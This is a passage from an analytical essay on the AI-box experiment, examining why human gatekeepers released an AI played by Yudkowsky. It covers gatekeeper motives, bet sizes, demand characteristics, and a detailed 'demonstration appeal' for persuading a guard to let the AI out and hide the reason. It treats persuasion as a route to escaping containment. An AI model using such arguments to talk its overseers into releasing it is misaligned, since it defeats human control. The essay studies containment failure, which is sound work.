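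An interview would have revealed weak commitment, but it would also have changed the gatekeeper's incentives, because someone who has just explained to a mailing list why the AI must never leave has more to lose by releasing it an hour later. If releases became rarer after such interviews, it would be hard to tell whether the earlier gatekeepers had been half-hearted or the new ones were afraid of looking foolish. The interview would be most informative if the gatekeeper released the AI anyway. It would do little to detect shared premises, since a gatekeeper can give excellent reasons for keeping the AI in and still hold the beliefs that an AI player would exploit.

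Yudkowsky took a smaller step when he invited other people to take over the game. In *Bah, everyone wants to be the gatekeeper. What we NEED are AIs*, he asked prospective gatekeepers to state whether they believed that no human-level mind could persuade them, and whether they believed that not even a transhuman AI could. He also asked players to announce each game beforehand, to give some idea of the statistics. His questions to gatekeepers are useful for gauging their confidence, but he did not include Finney's question about motive.

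The best evidence of weak commitment comes from Shulman, who later wrote that he had gone into the game intending to be indifferent to the stakes and wanting mainly to see Yudkowsky's methods. Another reader told him that he hadn't taken the game seriously, because a gatekeeper should act as if he were guarding a potentially dangerous AI, whatever his real stakes. That is a little harsh, since a person can play a guard conscientiously and still be more interested in what the AI will say than in winning. But Shulman's account closely fits Finney's worry, and it is a better explanation of why he released the AI than his later job is. In the same exchange, a commenter who appears to be Shulman wrote that he still supported some kinds of boxing, and that the game provided only "a bit of evidence" against it. If that was Shulman, he didn't release the AI out of agreement with Yudkowsky about boxing.

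Russell and McFadzean left no comparable account. McFadzean thought seriously before saying he could not imagine losing, which suggests conviction, but his willingness to continue for twice the required time could mean he was either stubborn or fascinated.

### Demand characteristics

Psychologists have a related worry about volunteers. In 1962 Martin Orne, an American psychiatrist and psychologist, used the term "demand characteristics" for the cues that let participants work out what an experimenter expects to find. He argued that many participants want the research to succeed and so tend to supply the expected result. In one trial he gave each participant some 2,000 sheets of additions, took away his watch and told him to work until the experimenter returned. The experimenter gave up first, after five and a half hours. Orne then told participants to tear each finished sheet into at least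 32 pieces before starting the next, and they still worked for hours because they assumed the task had some purpose.

The AI-box gatekeepers could easily guess the expected result, because Yudkowsky said openly that the experiment was meant to show advocates of boxing that they were wrong. McFadzean also had the example of Russell, who had already released the AI. A volunteer who wanted to help could have done so by letting the AI out.

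There are good reasons to doubt that this explains the releases. Orne's participants had no opinion about additions, while the gatekeepers had publicly taken a side and the game instructed them to resist. Yudkowsky's announcement lists Russell and McFadzean as the "experimenter", so they could have seen themselves as running the test rather than as its subjects. Orne also suspected that very obvious cues might backfire, because participants who know exactly what the researcher wants may overcorrect in trying to be honest.

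Demand characteristics more plausibly affected how the gatekeepers played than what they decided. A cooperative volunteer listens, answers questions and enters into the story, which gives the AI player more chances to persuade them. Wallace was this kind of volunteer, but he still kept the AI in. He wrote that he had signed up to play the experiment out properly and find out what would really happen, and that he was so immersed that he would probably have worked an earthquake into the scene before leaving the keyboard.

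## Small sums of money and no real danger

According to the stakes explanation, gatekeepers gave in because they had little reason to hold out. However immersed a gatekeeper was, he knew that there was no real AI and nothing terrible would happen if he lost. Russell missed out on only $10 by releasing Yudkowsky, while the guard in the story was risking the future of humanity. The explanation implies that someone guarding a dangerous AI would try much harder.

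Finney's question to Yudkowsky about the gatekeepers' motives suggested the same explanation, since a gatekeeper can conscientiously pretend to fear the AI and still have no reason of his own to care whether it gets out.

### What a release cost the gatekeeper

Yudkowsky would have paid Russell $10 and McFadzean $20 for holding out, and they risked none of their own money. McFadzean evidently did not care much about his $20, since he went on talking long after he could have collected it.

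Some outsiders thought even $10 should have been enough to keep the AI in the box. One Something Awful member quoted in *Shut up and do the impossible!* could not see why anyone would take the AI player seriously "when there's $10 to be had".

A commenter under the post described how a small bet might affect his decision in Doug S.'s example, where the AI hands over source code that looks clean. He would have refused to release the AI, partly because he did not want to lose $10 and partly because it could have faked the results. If he had been playing just for fun, with no wager and no real commitment to treating the AI as a threat, he was not sure what he would have done. He would probably have put less effort into working out how the AI might be deceiving him, and he would have felt it was cheating to refuse merely because the argument was unsatisfying.

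If he is right about himself, a bet makes the gatekeeper look harder for flaws and lets him refuse with a clear conscience. A $10 bet could then matter more than its size suggests. This counts slightly against the stakes explanation, because Russell and McFadzean had a bet.

Yudkowsky listed an even bet as a possible variant of the game, in which the gatekeeper would also have to pay if he released the AI. He described this as a more severe handicap for the AI player and asked, "why would the AI party need an even larger handicap?" So before he had lost a game, he already expected his task to be harder if the gatekeeper's money was at stake. After his two losses, he wrote that games with higher stakes were "hard enough already".

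Low stakes can explain why nothing held the gatekeepers back, but not why they released the AI. Refusing was just as easy, paid a little, and spared them from announcing a defeat. They still needed some reason to let the AI out, whether a good argument, discomfort or sympathy for the character Yudkowsky was playing. More plausibly, the low stakes meant that this reason did not have to be very strong.

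### Shulman's account

Of the three gatekeepers who released Yudkowsky, only Shulman is known to have described his attitude to the money. In a forum exchange with Yudkowsky, he said he was the only gatekeeper to release him in the three later games. He recalled that he had meant to be indifferent to the stakes and had wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods. He also thought Yudkowsky could not win against anyone with "a meaningful outside-of-game motive to win", whether money or status. In his view, Yudkowsky became overconfident after beating him, accepted two more challenges and lost.

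In another discussion, Shulman recalled that the sums in the last three games were more than 100 times the earlier ones. That would put them above $1,000, which fits Yudkowsky's recollection that people were offering thousands. Shulman suspected that Wallace and D. Alex cared more about the money than he did.

He was also willing to bet against Yudkowsky in future high-stakes games, including those against people who mainly wanted to boast online that they had won, unless the gatekeeper's money was already in escrow, held by a third party. He did not explain this exception. Presumably he thought that gatekeepers who have already handed over their money may stop thinking of it as theirs to protect, which would put them in much the same position as Shulman had been.

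This testimony calls for caution because a person who has lost a game may prefer to remember that he was not trying very hard to win. But the account was not especially flattering to Shulman, since it invited the reply that he had failed to play the guard properly. It also made the release less useful for promoting the concerns he shared with Yudkowsky. He had little to gain by inventing the account, and it is the best evidence for the stakes explanation.

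This explanation is still incomplete. Shulman's curiosity explains why he played and listened, but he could have seen all of Yudkowsky's methods and then typed "no". His indifference to the money removed one reason to refuse. Something in the conversation must have given him a reason to release the AI, and he did not disclose it.

Curiosity can also make a gatekeeper vulnerable less directly. Yudkowsky proposed a harsher game in which the gatekeeper could destroy the AI at any time by typing two words, so the AI player could be sure of only one sentence. One reader thought that if they lost, it would be because they let the AI player talk for too long to see what he would write next. They expected to give in to this temptation more readily if the stakes were affordable than if they were huge. Shulman doubted that Yudkowsky would have a decent success rate in this version.

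McFadzean's game counts against Shulman's general claim. McFadzean was a well-known member of the community and had said that nothing could persuade him, so he had some status to lose, but he released Yudkowsky anyway. Shulman could answer that protecting this status was too weak a motive to be "meaningful", but unless he specifies in advance how strong a motive has to be, he can say the same about every gatekeeper who gives in.

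### Counting the five games

The results are only weak evidence for the stakes explanation. Gatekeepers released the AI in both games with small stakes and in one of the three with large stakes. If the three releases had fallen at random among the five games, both small-stakes games would have ended in release 30% of the time.

Three of the five games ended in a release. If stakes made no difference, each of the ten possible sets of three games would be equally likely to be the releases. Three of those sets include both small-stakes games, since the third release could be any of the three large-stakes games. Chance alone would therefore produce a split at least this strong with probability 3/10, so the split is weak evidence that stakes matter.

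The pattern is clearer if Shulman counts as a low-stakes gatekeeper because he did not care about the money. The AI was then released in all three low-stakes games and in neither high-stakes game. Only one of the ten arrangements gives this split, so the probability falls to 1/10. With only ten arrangements, no other division of these five games could give a lower probability.

| Grouping | Releases at low stakes | Releases at high stakes | Probability of a split at least this strong by chance |
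|---|---|---|---|
| By the sums agreed | 2 of 2 | 1 of 3 | 3/10 |
| Shulman moved to low stakes | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 1/10 |
| Shulman and Wallace moved to low stakes | 3 of 4 | 0 of 1 | 4/10 |

Moving Shulman out of the high-stakes group is a problem because he described his indifference to the money only after everybody in the discussion knew that he had released the AI. If he had kept it in, few people would have looked for evidence of that indifference, and his game would have stayed in the group as a success for the theory.

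A fair regrouping would apply the same test to every gatekeeper. Wallace also wrote that the money had not been his main concern, and that he had no "spare mental capacity" to think about it during the game. If his testimony counts the same way as Shulman's, he becomes a low-stakes gatekeeper who refused. D. Alex is then the only high-stakes gatekeeper, and the chance that his game would be one of the two refusals is 4/10. Shulman suspected that the money mattered more to Wallace than to him, but Wallace's own account does not support this.

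Even in the most favourable grouping, the three low-stakes games are also the first three that Yudkowsky played, and the two high-stakes games are the last two. Anything else that changed after the third game would fit the results equally well. Yudkowsky may have become overconfident, as Shulman thought, or the last two gatekeepers may have been more stubborn.

Grouping the games by the sums agreed does not avoid this difficulty. The two small-stakes games were against sincere advocates of boxing, while the three large-stakes games were against people Yudkowsky described as merely curious. The size of the bet and the type of gatekeeper changed together, so the results cannot separate their effects. If curious people give in more easily than committed advocates, as one might expect, the later refusals suggest that money had a strong enough effect to outweigh that difference, but with only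 three such games this is little more than a guess.

The stakes also changed for Yudkowsky. In the first two games the most he could lose was $10 or $20, and in the later ones he stood to gain thousands. He admitted that the money had tempted him and described his losing efforts as desperate. A commenter under the same post, making a different point, quoted Benjamin Franklin's warning that when two equally skilled people play for a considerable sum, the one who loves money most will lose, because his anxiety confuses him. Large bets may have made Yudkowsky less persuasive as well as making his opponents more determined. Only more games could distinguish these possibilities, and other people have since played some for money.

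### Whether a bet makes the game more realistic

In a comment on the 2008 post, a reader called David guessed that Yudkowsky would lose more often if a defeated gatekeeper had to pay thousands of dollars. Another reader pointed out that the end of the post already reported such games. David had also asked whether the extra money would make the game more or less like the situation it was meant to simulate.

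Wallace made his remarks about the money in reply to David. David did not dispute them, but he still guessed that large sums would change the outcome, and that the fate of humanity would be even more likely to.

Wallace's reply is good evidence that he did not spend the game calculating what a release would cost him, but weaker evidence that the money had no effect. The bet may have influenced how he prepared, or how suspicious he was from the start, without his thinking about it during the conversation. But if one accepts his account, he refused for reasons other than the money. That leaves the stakes explanation with only D. Alex as a clear case of a gatekeeper whom a large bet might have kept from releasing the AI, and nothing is known about what D. Alex was thinking.

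Another commenter, replying to the suggestion that Shulman had not taken the game seriously, argued that a bet makes the game less realistic. If the AI convinces the guard in the story that releasing it is best for the world, the guard has no reason to refuse, but a gatekeeper with money at stake still does. The commenter concluded that a game without stakes is the most realistic, "provided the gatekeeper is able to pretend they are actually in the ...".

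The first part of this argument is right. A guard who fears a dangerous AI has less reason to refuse as he becomes convinced that it is safe, but a $5,000 bet gives him the same reason to refuse whatever he believes about the AI. A gatekeeper might therefore lose the argument completely and still keep the AI in to save his money. His refusal would be weak evidence that a real guard would have refused. D. Alex's game may have ended this way.

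The commenter's argument depends mostly on the proviso, though. With no bet, only the gatekeeper's ability to pretend he is afraid keeps him from releasing the AI. If he pretends half-heartedly, he may accept an argument for release that he would have examined for weeks if a mistake could kill him. A real guard would also have personal reasons to refuse, such as keeping his job, whether or not the AI was safe, so a constant pressure to say "no" is not entirely artificial. A real AI would also give him real reasons to release it.

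The sums in the later bets were also less frightening than they seem. Yudkowsky first made sure that each challenger could afford to lose. In the offer he quoted, the challenger would pay $5,000 if persuaded, with no mention of receiving anything if he held out. If those were the full terms, he could at best break even. People accept such a bet because they want to see what happens and are prepared to pay for it, which is close to how Shulman described himself.

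One reader of the post, by contrast, had been ready to stake $2,000 against $100 of Yudkowsky's that he would keep the AI in. That bet breaks even if the chance of a release is 100/2,100, or about 5%, so anybody who offers it for profit must think the chance is lower. He said a real transhuman AI very probably could persuade him, and doubted only that Yudkowsky could do it in a "toy situation". A large stake may therefore be a sign that a gatekeeper is already confident, as well as a reason for him to resist. If Wallace and D. Alex were like this reader, they might have refused for $10 too.

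### The comparison with prison guards

Prison guards face a version of the gatekeeper's task with real consequences. *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* (2023) uses them to cast doubt on the AI-box results. Yudkowsky has apparently talked himself out of a box about half the time, but the essayist very much doubts that he could persuade a prison guard to release him within a few hours. Guards rarely release prisoners voluntarily, even prisoners more intelligent than they are.

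The essayist concludes that people who think a lot about unusual AI scenarios and are unusually willing to change their minds make bad guards for an AI. The essayist would prefer guards who sincerely hold a simple morality, like the hobbits in Tolkien's novel, or who have been trained or chosen to ignore new arguments. This is a version of the selection explanation, but the comparison supports the stakes explanation at least as well, because a prison guard has much more to lose than Russell or McFadzean had.

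One commenter on the essay thought a prison was too different from an AI box for the comparison to be useful. A guard who lets a prisoner walk out will almost certainly get caught, so he would need an enormous reward or threat to do it, and most prisoners can offer or threaten very little. The few who could arrange an escape would have to spend the rest of their lives in hiding, which makes escape less attractive to them.

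Another commenter answered that some of the same pressures would apply to someone guarding a real AI. A researcher who released one might face a hostile press and perhaps arrest, but the game does not require the gatekeeper to imagine a researcher who fears these things. The AI player can even declare that nobody will arrest the researcher. This is a fair criticism of the game, although the protocol lets the gatekeeper ignore such declarations.

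The protocol also differs from a prison in that it assumes the gatekeeper has a recognised right to release the AI, while a prison guard has no right to release anybody. A guard who becomes convinced by a prisoner that he is innocent has a reason to contact a lawyer, but can leave the door locked without feeling that he has decided the case. In this respect the gatekeeper is more like a parole board, which does release prisoners, based partly on what they tell it.

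Prisoners have occasionally manipulated staff despite the penalties staff face for helping them. In 2015 Joyce Mitchell, a civilian employee at a prison in upstate New York, smuggled tools to two inmates, and both escaped. They had spent months winning her over, so the case fits the essayist's doubt that a few hours would be enough. It also shows that fear of prison does not stop every staff member from giving in to a patient manipulator.

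The comparison gives good reason to expect a well-run laboratory to do better than Russell and McFadzean did. It cannot show how much of the improvement would come from higher stakes, because prison guards also have less authority, work alongside colleagues and follow rules for responding to a prisoner's convincing plea. A laboratory could copy these arrangements without putting its guards' money at risk.

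### Money in other experiments

Economists have long studied whether people behave differently in experiments when their choices affect their pay. In *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, Camerer and Hogarth (1999) reviewed 74 experiments that offered participants no money, a little or a lot for doing well. Most often, the money had no effect on average performance, although higher pay usually made the results less variable. The money often helped in judgement tasks where extra effort produces better answers.

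Later work gives even less reason to expect large effects of financial incentives on performance. *Financial Incentives and Performance* (Cala, Havranek and colleagues, 2022) collected 1,568 estimates from economics research and corrected them for publication bias, the tendency for striking results to be published more often than dull ones. After this correction, the effect in field experiments, which take place in ordinary settings such as workplaces, was zero or tiny, whatever the size of the reward. In laboratory experiments, it was statistically significant but weak.

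Taken at face value, these results suggest that raising the bet from $10 to thousands of dollars might have changed little. But most of this research measures how well people perform a task, and people who want to do better at a difficult task may lack the ability. A gatekeeper who wants to keep his money needs no skill to type "no", so a reward can affect his decision even if it would not improve his score on a test.

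Camerer and Hogarth's finding about what they called "presentation" effects, such as generosity and risk-seeking, is closer to the gatekeeper's situation. Incentives reduced these effects, which means people tend to be less generous and more cautious when it costs them real money. Releasing the AI can be both a kindness to a sympathetic character and a gamble on its honesty, so larger bets should make releases rarer. This evidence is indirect, since none of these experiments involved someone pleading for his freedom for two hours, but it points in the direction Shulman suggested.

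They also noted that no replicated study had eliminated violations of rationality purely by raising the incentives. If Yudkowsky won by leading a gatekeeper into a subtle error, a larger bet might not have helped the gatekeeper notice it. The larger bet could still have led him to refuse, because he could decide to keep his money without finding the error.

The direction of payment might matter too. Russell and McFadzean stood to miss a gain, while the later gatekeepers stood to suffer a loss, and many economists think that people dislike losses more than they like equal gains. Ferraro and Tracy (2022), in *A reassessment of the potential for loss‑framed incentive contracts to increase productivity*, combined studies of workers whose pay was described either as a bonus to earn or as a sum they would lose by doing badly. Describing it as a loss raised productivity by 0.33 standard deviations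 in laboratory experiments but only 0.02 in field experiments. (A standard deviation measures how much individuals typically differ from the average.) They also found signs of publication bias. If money did make the later gatekeepers more resistant, the amount is therefore a more likely reason than the prospect of a loss.

### Doubting that the harm is real

The other half of the stakes explanation concerns danger. The best-known evidence on this comes from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments at Yale University in the early 1960s. An experimenter told each participant to give a man in another room a stronger electric shock each time the man answered a question wrongly. The man was an accomplice and the shocks were fake. Many participants continued to the highest level, and Milgram took this as evidence that ordinary people will seriously harm a stranger if an authority tells them to.

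Some of Milgram's participants suspected that nobody was being hurt. Gina Perry and colleagues (2020), in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, reanalysed an unpublished study by Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata, who had compared participants' beliefs with the shocks they gave. In 18 of 23 variations, those who fully believed they were causing pain gave lower shocks on average than those who had doubts. Perry and her colleagues concluded that scepticism had inflated obedience.

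Every AI-box gatekeeper knew that no AI existed. If doubt about the harm made Milgram's participants more willing to press the switch, knowing that there was no harm could have made gatekeepers more willing to release the AI. This evidence suggests that a guard who believed in the danger would be harder to persuade.

The comparison is suggestive but has two weaknesses. First, Milgram's participants reported their beliefs after the experiment, when those who had given the strongest shocks had a motive to say they had never believed in them. Some of the difference in reported belief may therefore be an excuse for obeying rather than a cause of it. Second, Milgram's experimenter urged participants to continue, so a sceptic could avoid an argument by going along with him. The gatekeeper was told to resist, and his disbelief could help him do so, because he could reply that he was only talking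 to Yudkowsky.

A gatekeeper who doesn't believe the AI is real knows that releasing it is harmless, but most of the AI's reasons for wanting to be released are then irrelevant to him too. His disbelief would help Yudkowsky most if he took the AI's arguments seriously as part of the story but remembered, when deciding, that a mistake would cost him only $10.

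## Appeals to the public value of a release

A gatekeeper can defeat any appeal made within the role-play by remembering that he is really talking to Yudkowsky. Several readers guessed that Yudkowsky got around this by stepping out of character. He could have made the demonstration appeal, the argument that a reported release would do good by making people take the dangers of AI seriously.

The guess is attractive because it gives the real gatekeeper, not only the character he plays, a reason to lose the game. If he believes that his defeat will help protect humanity, he may accept the loss of the $10 and the embarrassment of admitting that he gave in. The web page *AI-Box Experiment* calls this the "meta-experiment argument" and says its advantage is that it works even on a gatekeeper who drops out of character.

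### Four versions of the appeal

In a 2008 comment on *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Michael G.R. imagined how the conversation might go. Yudkowsky first explains that a great many kinds of AI are possible and that building the wrong one could easily destroy the world. He then argues that people must build AI very carefully, guided by a theory of how to make it friendly, and that even a tiny improvement in the odds is worth a lot. Finally, he points out that the experiment is public, so people who build AI in future will look back on it and learn from an unexplained release that the same thing could happen to them, with an AI more intelligent than Yudkowsky. Michael G.R. added that he had only just thought of this.

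Silas Barta, in the same discussion, reasoned backwards from the result. When he first read about the experiment a year earlier, he thought Yudkowsky could not win, because the gatekeeper would have to knowingly give up money and show everyone that he was gullible. Barta now thought a gatekeeper might do this if he believed that a public defeat would stimulate interest in friendly AI and the Singularity, and that such interest would be good.

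Robert Miles later posted the most detailed version of this argument. He had already objected that Yudkowsky could not carry out a superhuman AI's threats, and he made this limitation part of his case. A real AI could persuade its guard in ways that no human player can, so a guard who holds out against a human could easily be doing so only because the player is human. The public might still conclude from his refusal that boxing works.

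In 2011 Arepo reported a version that came from a friend. It assumes a gatekeeper who does not want humanity to create AI at all. Such a person should try to make its creation less likely, and a release would help by seeming to show that even the most closely guarded AI is dangerous. Arepo found the later steps hard to resist but thought the starting assumption "far from clear". It is also an odd argument for Yudkowsky to have made, since he wanted people to build a friendly AI, and Michael G.R.'s version is closer to Yudkowsky's aims.

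Some readers, including Miles, thought the appeal would work on them. Another commenter, handoflixue, had said that in Doug S.'s example he would keep the AI in after inspecting its source code. He conceded that Michael G.R.'s reasoning was probably enough to make him release it, and said he had seen no other argument that was. People who read an argument calmly may misjudge what would move them in a game, but these reactions are some evidence that an intelligent person could lose this way.

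### What a defender of boxing would have to concede

Miles's version has five steps.

1. Somebody will very probably build a superhuman AI sooner or later, and it will be extremely dangerous.
2. Such an AI will always be able to persuade its guard to release it.
3. If the gatekeeper refuses to release Yudkowsky, the public result will make people more inclined to trust boxing.
4. People who trust boxing are likely to be destroyed by the AI they try to box, and the harm of encouraging them far outweighs $10.
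5. The gatekeeper should therefore pretend that Yudkowsky persuaded him, and never tell anyone what really happened.

A defender of boxing normally already accepts that AI is dangerous, but he has to stop believing that the box would hold before this appeal can persuade him to release the AI. Until he does, the rest of the argument gives him a reason to refuse, because if boxing works, a public refusal encourages people to take a useful precaution and a public release discourages them from taking it.

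This is the main difficulty with the appeal as an explanation, and DanielLC raised it by objecting that Yudkowsky would then not have needed an experiment. Arepo's answer, about the wider audience for the result, explains why Yudkowsky might still want a release, but not how he changed the gatekeeper's mind about boxing.

A commenter named ata made a related objection under the 2008 post. Ata argued that the experiment is worthwhile only if the gatekeeper believes in boxing and wants to show that it works, so it would be strange for him to release the AI because doing so might lead researchers to give up on boxing.

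Paul Christiano, who later became a prominent AI safety researcher, suggested a way around this. Yudkowsky might have combined an extremely compelling argument that boxing would fail with a claim about the effects of the result. Ata replied that Yudkowsky ran the games to convince people that boxing would fail, so he would have published such an argument unless it was persuasive but fallacious. In that case, Ata said, Yudkowsky could use it in the game, where the rules freed him from ordinary ethics, but would not use it when speaking as himself. Ata thought this possible but too clever to fit Yudkowsky's statement that there was no clever trick. Christiano could imagine other reasons for keeping a good argument private, but he agreed that this was not the most likely explanation.

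These objections are strong against Miles's version and weaker against the others. Barta's gatekeeper only has to think that AI risk deserves more attention and that a surprising result will attract some. He can still believe in boxing as one precaution among several. So can Michael G.R.'s gatekeeper, as long as he thinks AI developers also need a theory of friendliness and are neglecting it.

The gatekeeper doesn't need to be fully persuaded, even on the narrower question of whether the box would hold. Two hours of argument might reduce his confidence in boxing from 95% to 60%. He might then decide that trusting boxing too much is a worse mistake than trusting it too little, and that a release would push public opinion in the safer direction. If Shulman did write the comment saying that he still supported some kinds of boxing, his release is compatible with a mild version of the appeal but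 hard to reconcile with Miles's version.

*AI-Box Experiment* notes that the milder versions still work only on a gatekeeper who believes that the Singularity will occur, or that drawing attention to it and to AI research is good. Such people were common on SL4 but rare elsewhere. The demonstration appeal therefore depends much more on who the gatekeepers were than an appeal to pity would.

The comparison with $10 seems the easiest step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a public refusal would raise the chance of human extinction by one in a trillion, and that the gatekeeper values a life at $1 million. About six billion people were alive in 2002, so the expected loss is 0.006 lives, or $6,000. That is far more than $10, and more than the $5,000 that one later challenger offered.

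An effect that small could just as easily count against the release. A false demonstration might lead a laboratory to neglect containment, or discredit people who warn about AI if the truth came out. Nobody can measure a one-in-a-trillion effect from a chat between two mailing-list members, so the gatekeeper can only judge whether a release would do more good than harm. That judgement depends mostly on what he already thinks about boxing.

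### Whether the rules allow it

Under the protocol, the AI player "may not offer any real-world considerations" to persuade the gatekeeper. Readers have disagreed about whether this rule covers the demonstration appeal.

Ata thought it did. On this broad reading, any appeal to real effects is a real-world consideration, no matter who causes them. Ata added that an AI player who breaks character seems to violate the spirit of the experiment anyway.

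On the narrow reading, the rule against real-world material stakes covers only what the AI player gives, promises or threatens. Handoflixue took the rule to concern tangible benefits to the gatekeeper, and saw the effect on public opinion as a real consequence that the AI player had not arranged. He also pointed out that the protocol lets the gatekeeper drop out of character, and inferred that breaking character was not a serious offence. Miles conceded that the appeal arguably broke the rule, but argued that the AI player "isn't offering anything, merely pointing out things that already exist".

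The wording allows either reading. In everyday English, a "consideration" is a reason to do something, but in contract law it is what one party gives in exchange for the other's promise. Yudkowsky's examples, a payment of $100 and a gang of thugs, suggest the second meaning, as does his summary that the game should involve no real-world material stakes beyond the agreed sum. Some later players have read the rule this way. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* summarizes it as a ban on "real-world incentives" and mentions bribes and threats of physical harm, but not appeals to the public good.

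The narrow reading therefore fits the text slightly better. It is less clear that the appeal is consistent with the purpose of the game. Barta argued that it is, because the question is whether a smart enough mind could come up with a convincing argument that the gatekeeper had not anticipated, and this appeal is one. But according to the protocol, the AI player's rules reflect the claim that a transhuman AI could take over a human mind through a text-only terminal. A real AI could hardly tell its guard that it is harmless and that releasing it will warn people about dangerous AIs. Even handoflixue, who would have given in to the appeal, could not see how to adapt it for a real AI in a box.

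In *About the AI-Box experiment*, JGWeissman replied to the anonymous opening post by quoting the rule on real-world considerations and Yudkowsky's denial that he violated the spirit of the experiment. Together, the rule and the denial make the demonstration appeal less likely. If Yudkowsky thought the game was about what an AI could do, he would probably have regarded an argument that only a human could use as a violation. But if he shared Barta's view of the game's purpose, he could have used the appeal and still written the denial honestly.

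Yudkowsky's remark that there was "no super-clever special trick" is harder to reconcile with the demonstration appeal, because stepping outside the game to argue that losing it would help humanity is a clever trick. A reader who heard the remark and later learned that he had relied on this appeal would have good reason to feel misled, even if one could argue that the main task was convincing the gatekeeper that boxing was dangerous, and that this was the hard way.

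The rules cannot completely exclude the appeal, partly because the gatekeeper has the final say on what they mean. If Yudkowsky had made the argument and the gatekeeper had accepted it as fair, it would have counted as fair under the protocol. Yudkowsky has said that he followed the AI player's rules against Russell and McFadzean, but this adds little evidence because he drafted those rules afterwards, knowing what he had done.

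Wallace's assurance that there were "no cheap tricks" seems more direct at first, because he was replying to Barta's guess and addressed him by name. It most naturally means that Barta had guessed wrong, at least about Wallace's game.

Ron Garret objected that Barta's approach was within the spirit and the letter of the protocol, so Wallace's assurance had not ruled it out. Barta agreed that the assurance did not help, because Wallace might be relying on "secret rules" that outsiders could only guess at.

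Another commenter suggested to Wallace that Yudkowsky could have used the public importance of the game more modestly, by telling the gatekeeper that the experiment had serious consequences and that he should really play it instead of just repeating "no". This would get the gatekeeper to listen, though it would not itself be a reason to release the AI. It is probably the least objectionable form of the appeal, since the rules already require the gatekeeper to pay attention. It also fits Wallace's remark that he had signed up to find out what would really happen. Wallace did not say whether Yudkowsky had told him anything like this.

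### Misleading the public

DanielLC also objected that the appeal would require Yudkowsky and every gatekeeper to lie, and he understood Yudkowsky to be extremely averse to lying. Arepo agreed that the method went against the spirit of the experiment but saw nothing in Yudkowsky's statements that contradicted it.

"Lie" is slightly too strong for what the gatekeeper would have to do. Under the rules, he releases the AI by saying that he does, so a gatekeeper who accepts the demonstration appeal and reports a release is telling the truth about the outcome. The secrecy rule prevents him from giving his reason. He still misleads people, because they will assume he gave in to something an AI might say, and he knows the real explanation would impress them much less.

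This makes the appeal easier for an honest person to accept, but the release still does good only if the public draws a conclusion that the gatekeeper knows the conversation does not support. Miles recognised this when he wrote that the gatekeeper should "pretend" that Yudkowsky had persuaded him.

A gatekeeper who accepted Miles's argument could reply that a refusal would mislead people too. If he believes that a real AI would beat him but Yudkowsky cannot, announcing that he kept the AI in will encourage a conclusion he thinks is false. He would then be choosing between two misleading results, one of which might help save lives.

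It would be more honest for him to keep the AI in, collect his $10, and announce that he no longer trusted boxing. The secrecy rule covers what happened in the conversation, not his later opinions about AI, and a well-known defender of boxing who changed his mind might influence people. The announcement would be less dramatic than a release, and some readers would discount it because he had kept the AI in. But a gatekeeper who disliked deception would have a good reason to prefer it, so the argument is weaker than Miles made it look.

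Other commenters argued about whether the deception would matter. christopherj thought that using the appeal would be cheating, but that Yudkowsky would still have convinced his opponent that gatekeepers are fallible, which was the point of the experiment. Moss_Piglet compared this to faking the cloning of Sasquatch and then claiming to be honest because the aim was to prove that Sasquatch could be cloned. Moss_Piglet did not think that Yudkowsky had cheated, but was right to reject christopherj's reasoning, because a gatekeeper who becomes convinced that other guards would fail has not shown that he would fail himself.

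The appeal also depends on secrecy afterwards, which Arepo counted in favour of this explanation. If Yudkowsky had used the appeal, he would have had an obvious reason not to publish the conversations, because everyone would see that the argument did not apply to a real AI. This is reasonable, but the secrecy is only weak evidence that he used it, because he proposed the secrecy rule before the first game and gave a reason for it that applies to any method of persuasion.

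A user called evand told Miles that publishing the argument contradicted it, because the argument required silence. If Miles really believed that public confidence in boxing could help to destroy humanity, evand said, he should not have given people an innocent explanation of the releases. Miles replied that he had posted the comment because he liked sharing clever ideas, and that he had not thought much about the consequences. He also thought that his comment differed from a public test, which can only be passed or failed. The comment would persuade few readers that boxing works, he thought, because anyone who found the argument convincing would already think that boxing fails.

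Evand accepted some of this but worried that publication would help future gatekeepers. A person who has already rejected an argument may resist it better in a game. That seems plausible, and it would make the demonstration appeal less useful now than in 2002, when nobody had publicly suggested it. Russell and McFadzean would have had to judge it for the first time during the conversation.

### The lost games and Yudkowsky's unease

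If the gatekeepers in the first three games released the AI out of concern for the public good, that concern should also have carried some weight in the last two. Wallace and D. Alex had more money at stake, but anyone who accepts that a refusal might help to destroy humanity should think $5,000 a small price for avoiding that risk. A gatekeeper who would give up $10 for this reason but not $5,000 is not taking the argument very seriously.

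Christiano drew the opposite conclusion from the losses. When he first heard of the experiment, he assumed that Yudkowsky had used the demonstration appeal. He thought this less likely after learning more about the set-up, but more likely after learning that some gatekeepers had refused, because he expected the appeal to work only some of the time. He is right that the losses are compatible with this explanation, since an argument that depends on a gatekeeper's opinions about boxing and publicity should fail against some people. But almost every method of persuasion would fail against some people, so the losses favour the demonstration appeal only over methods that should work on everyone.

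Publicity may also have differed between the games. Russell and McFadzean reported their results to SL4, and Yudkowsky linked to messages about both games from the page where he set out the rules. He wrote in *Shut up and do the impossible!* that he had never got around to adding the other three games. If the later gatekeepers expected few people to hear about their decisions, he could not plausibly have told them that refusing would do great harm. This would help to explain why Wallace and D. Alex refused, but it would also make the appeal a less likely explanation of Shulman's release.

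Shulman's own account also suggests that he did not release the AI to influence public opinion. He mentioned his curiosity and his indifference to the money, but not public opinion. He also said that Yudkowsky could not beat a gatekeeper with a serious motive to win, which would have undone much of the effect of a release meant to frighten people about boxing.

Yudkowsky's behaviour is also hard to explain if he believed the argument. In 2008 he told his readers about both of his losses, which few of them would otherwise have known about. Someone who thought that public refusals endangered humanity would have had good reason to keep quiet. He could still have used the argument, since he may have changed his mind after 2002, and the rules allowed him to say things he did not believe.

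Garret called Barta's theory "pretty compelling" but raised another problem with it. He saw nothing unethical in the approach, so he wondered why Yudkowsky was so troubled by the ethics of what he had done. He concluded that Yudkowsky had either won in some other way or feigned his unease as part of the act. The appeal does raise an ethical problem, because it involves misleading the public. But Yudkowsky's worries about going all-out and about informed consent fit hours of personal pressure much better than a calm argument about publicity.

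Yudkowsky could have used both. A gatekeeper under pressure might have wanted a respectable reason to give in, and the thought that his defeat would do some good would have comforted him. He might even have thought of it himself, since Russell and McFadzean both knew that the list was waiting for the result. It is more believable that the appeal contributed in this way than that it fully explains three releases.

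### Linked choices and acausal trade

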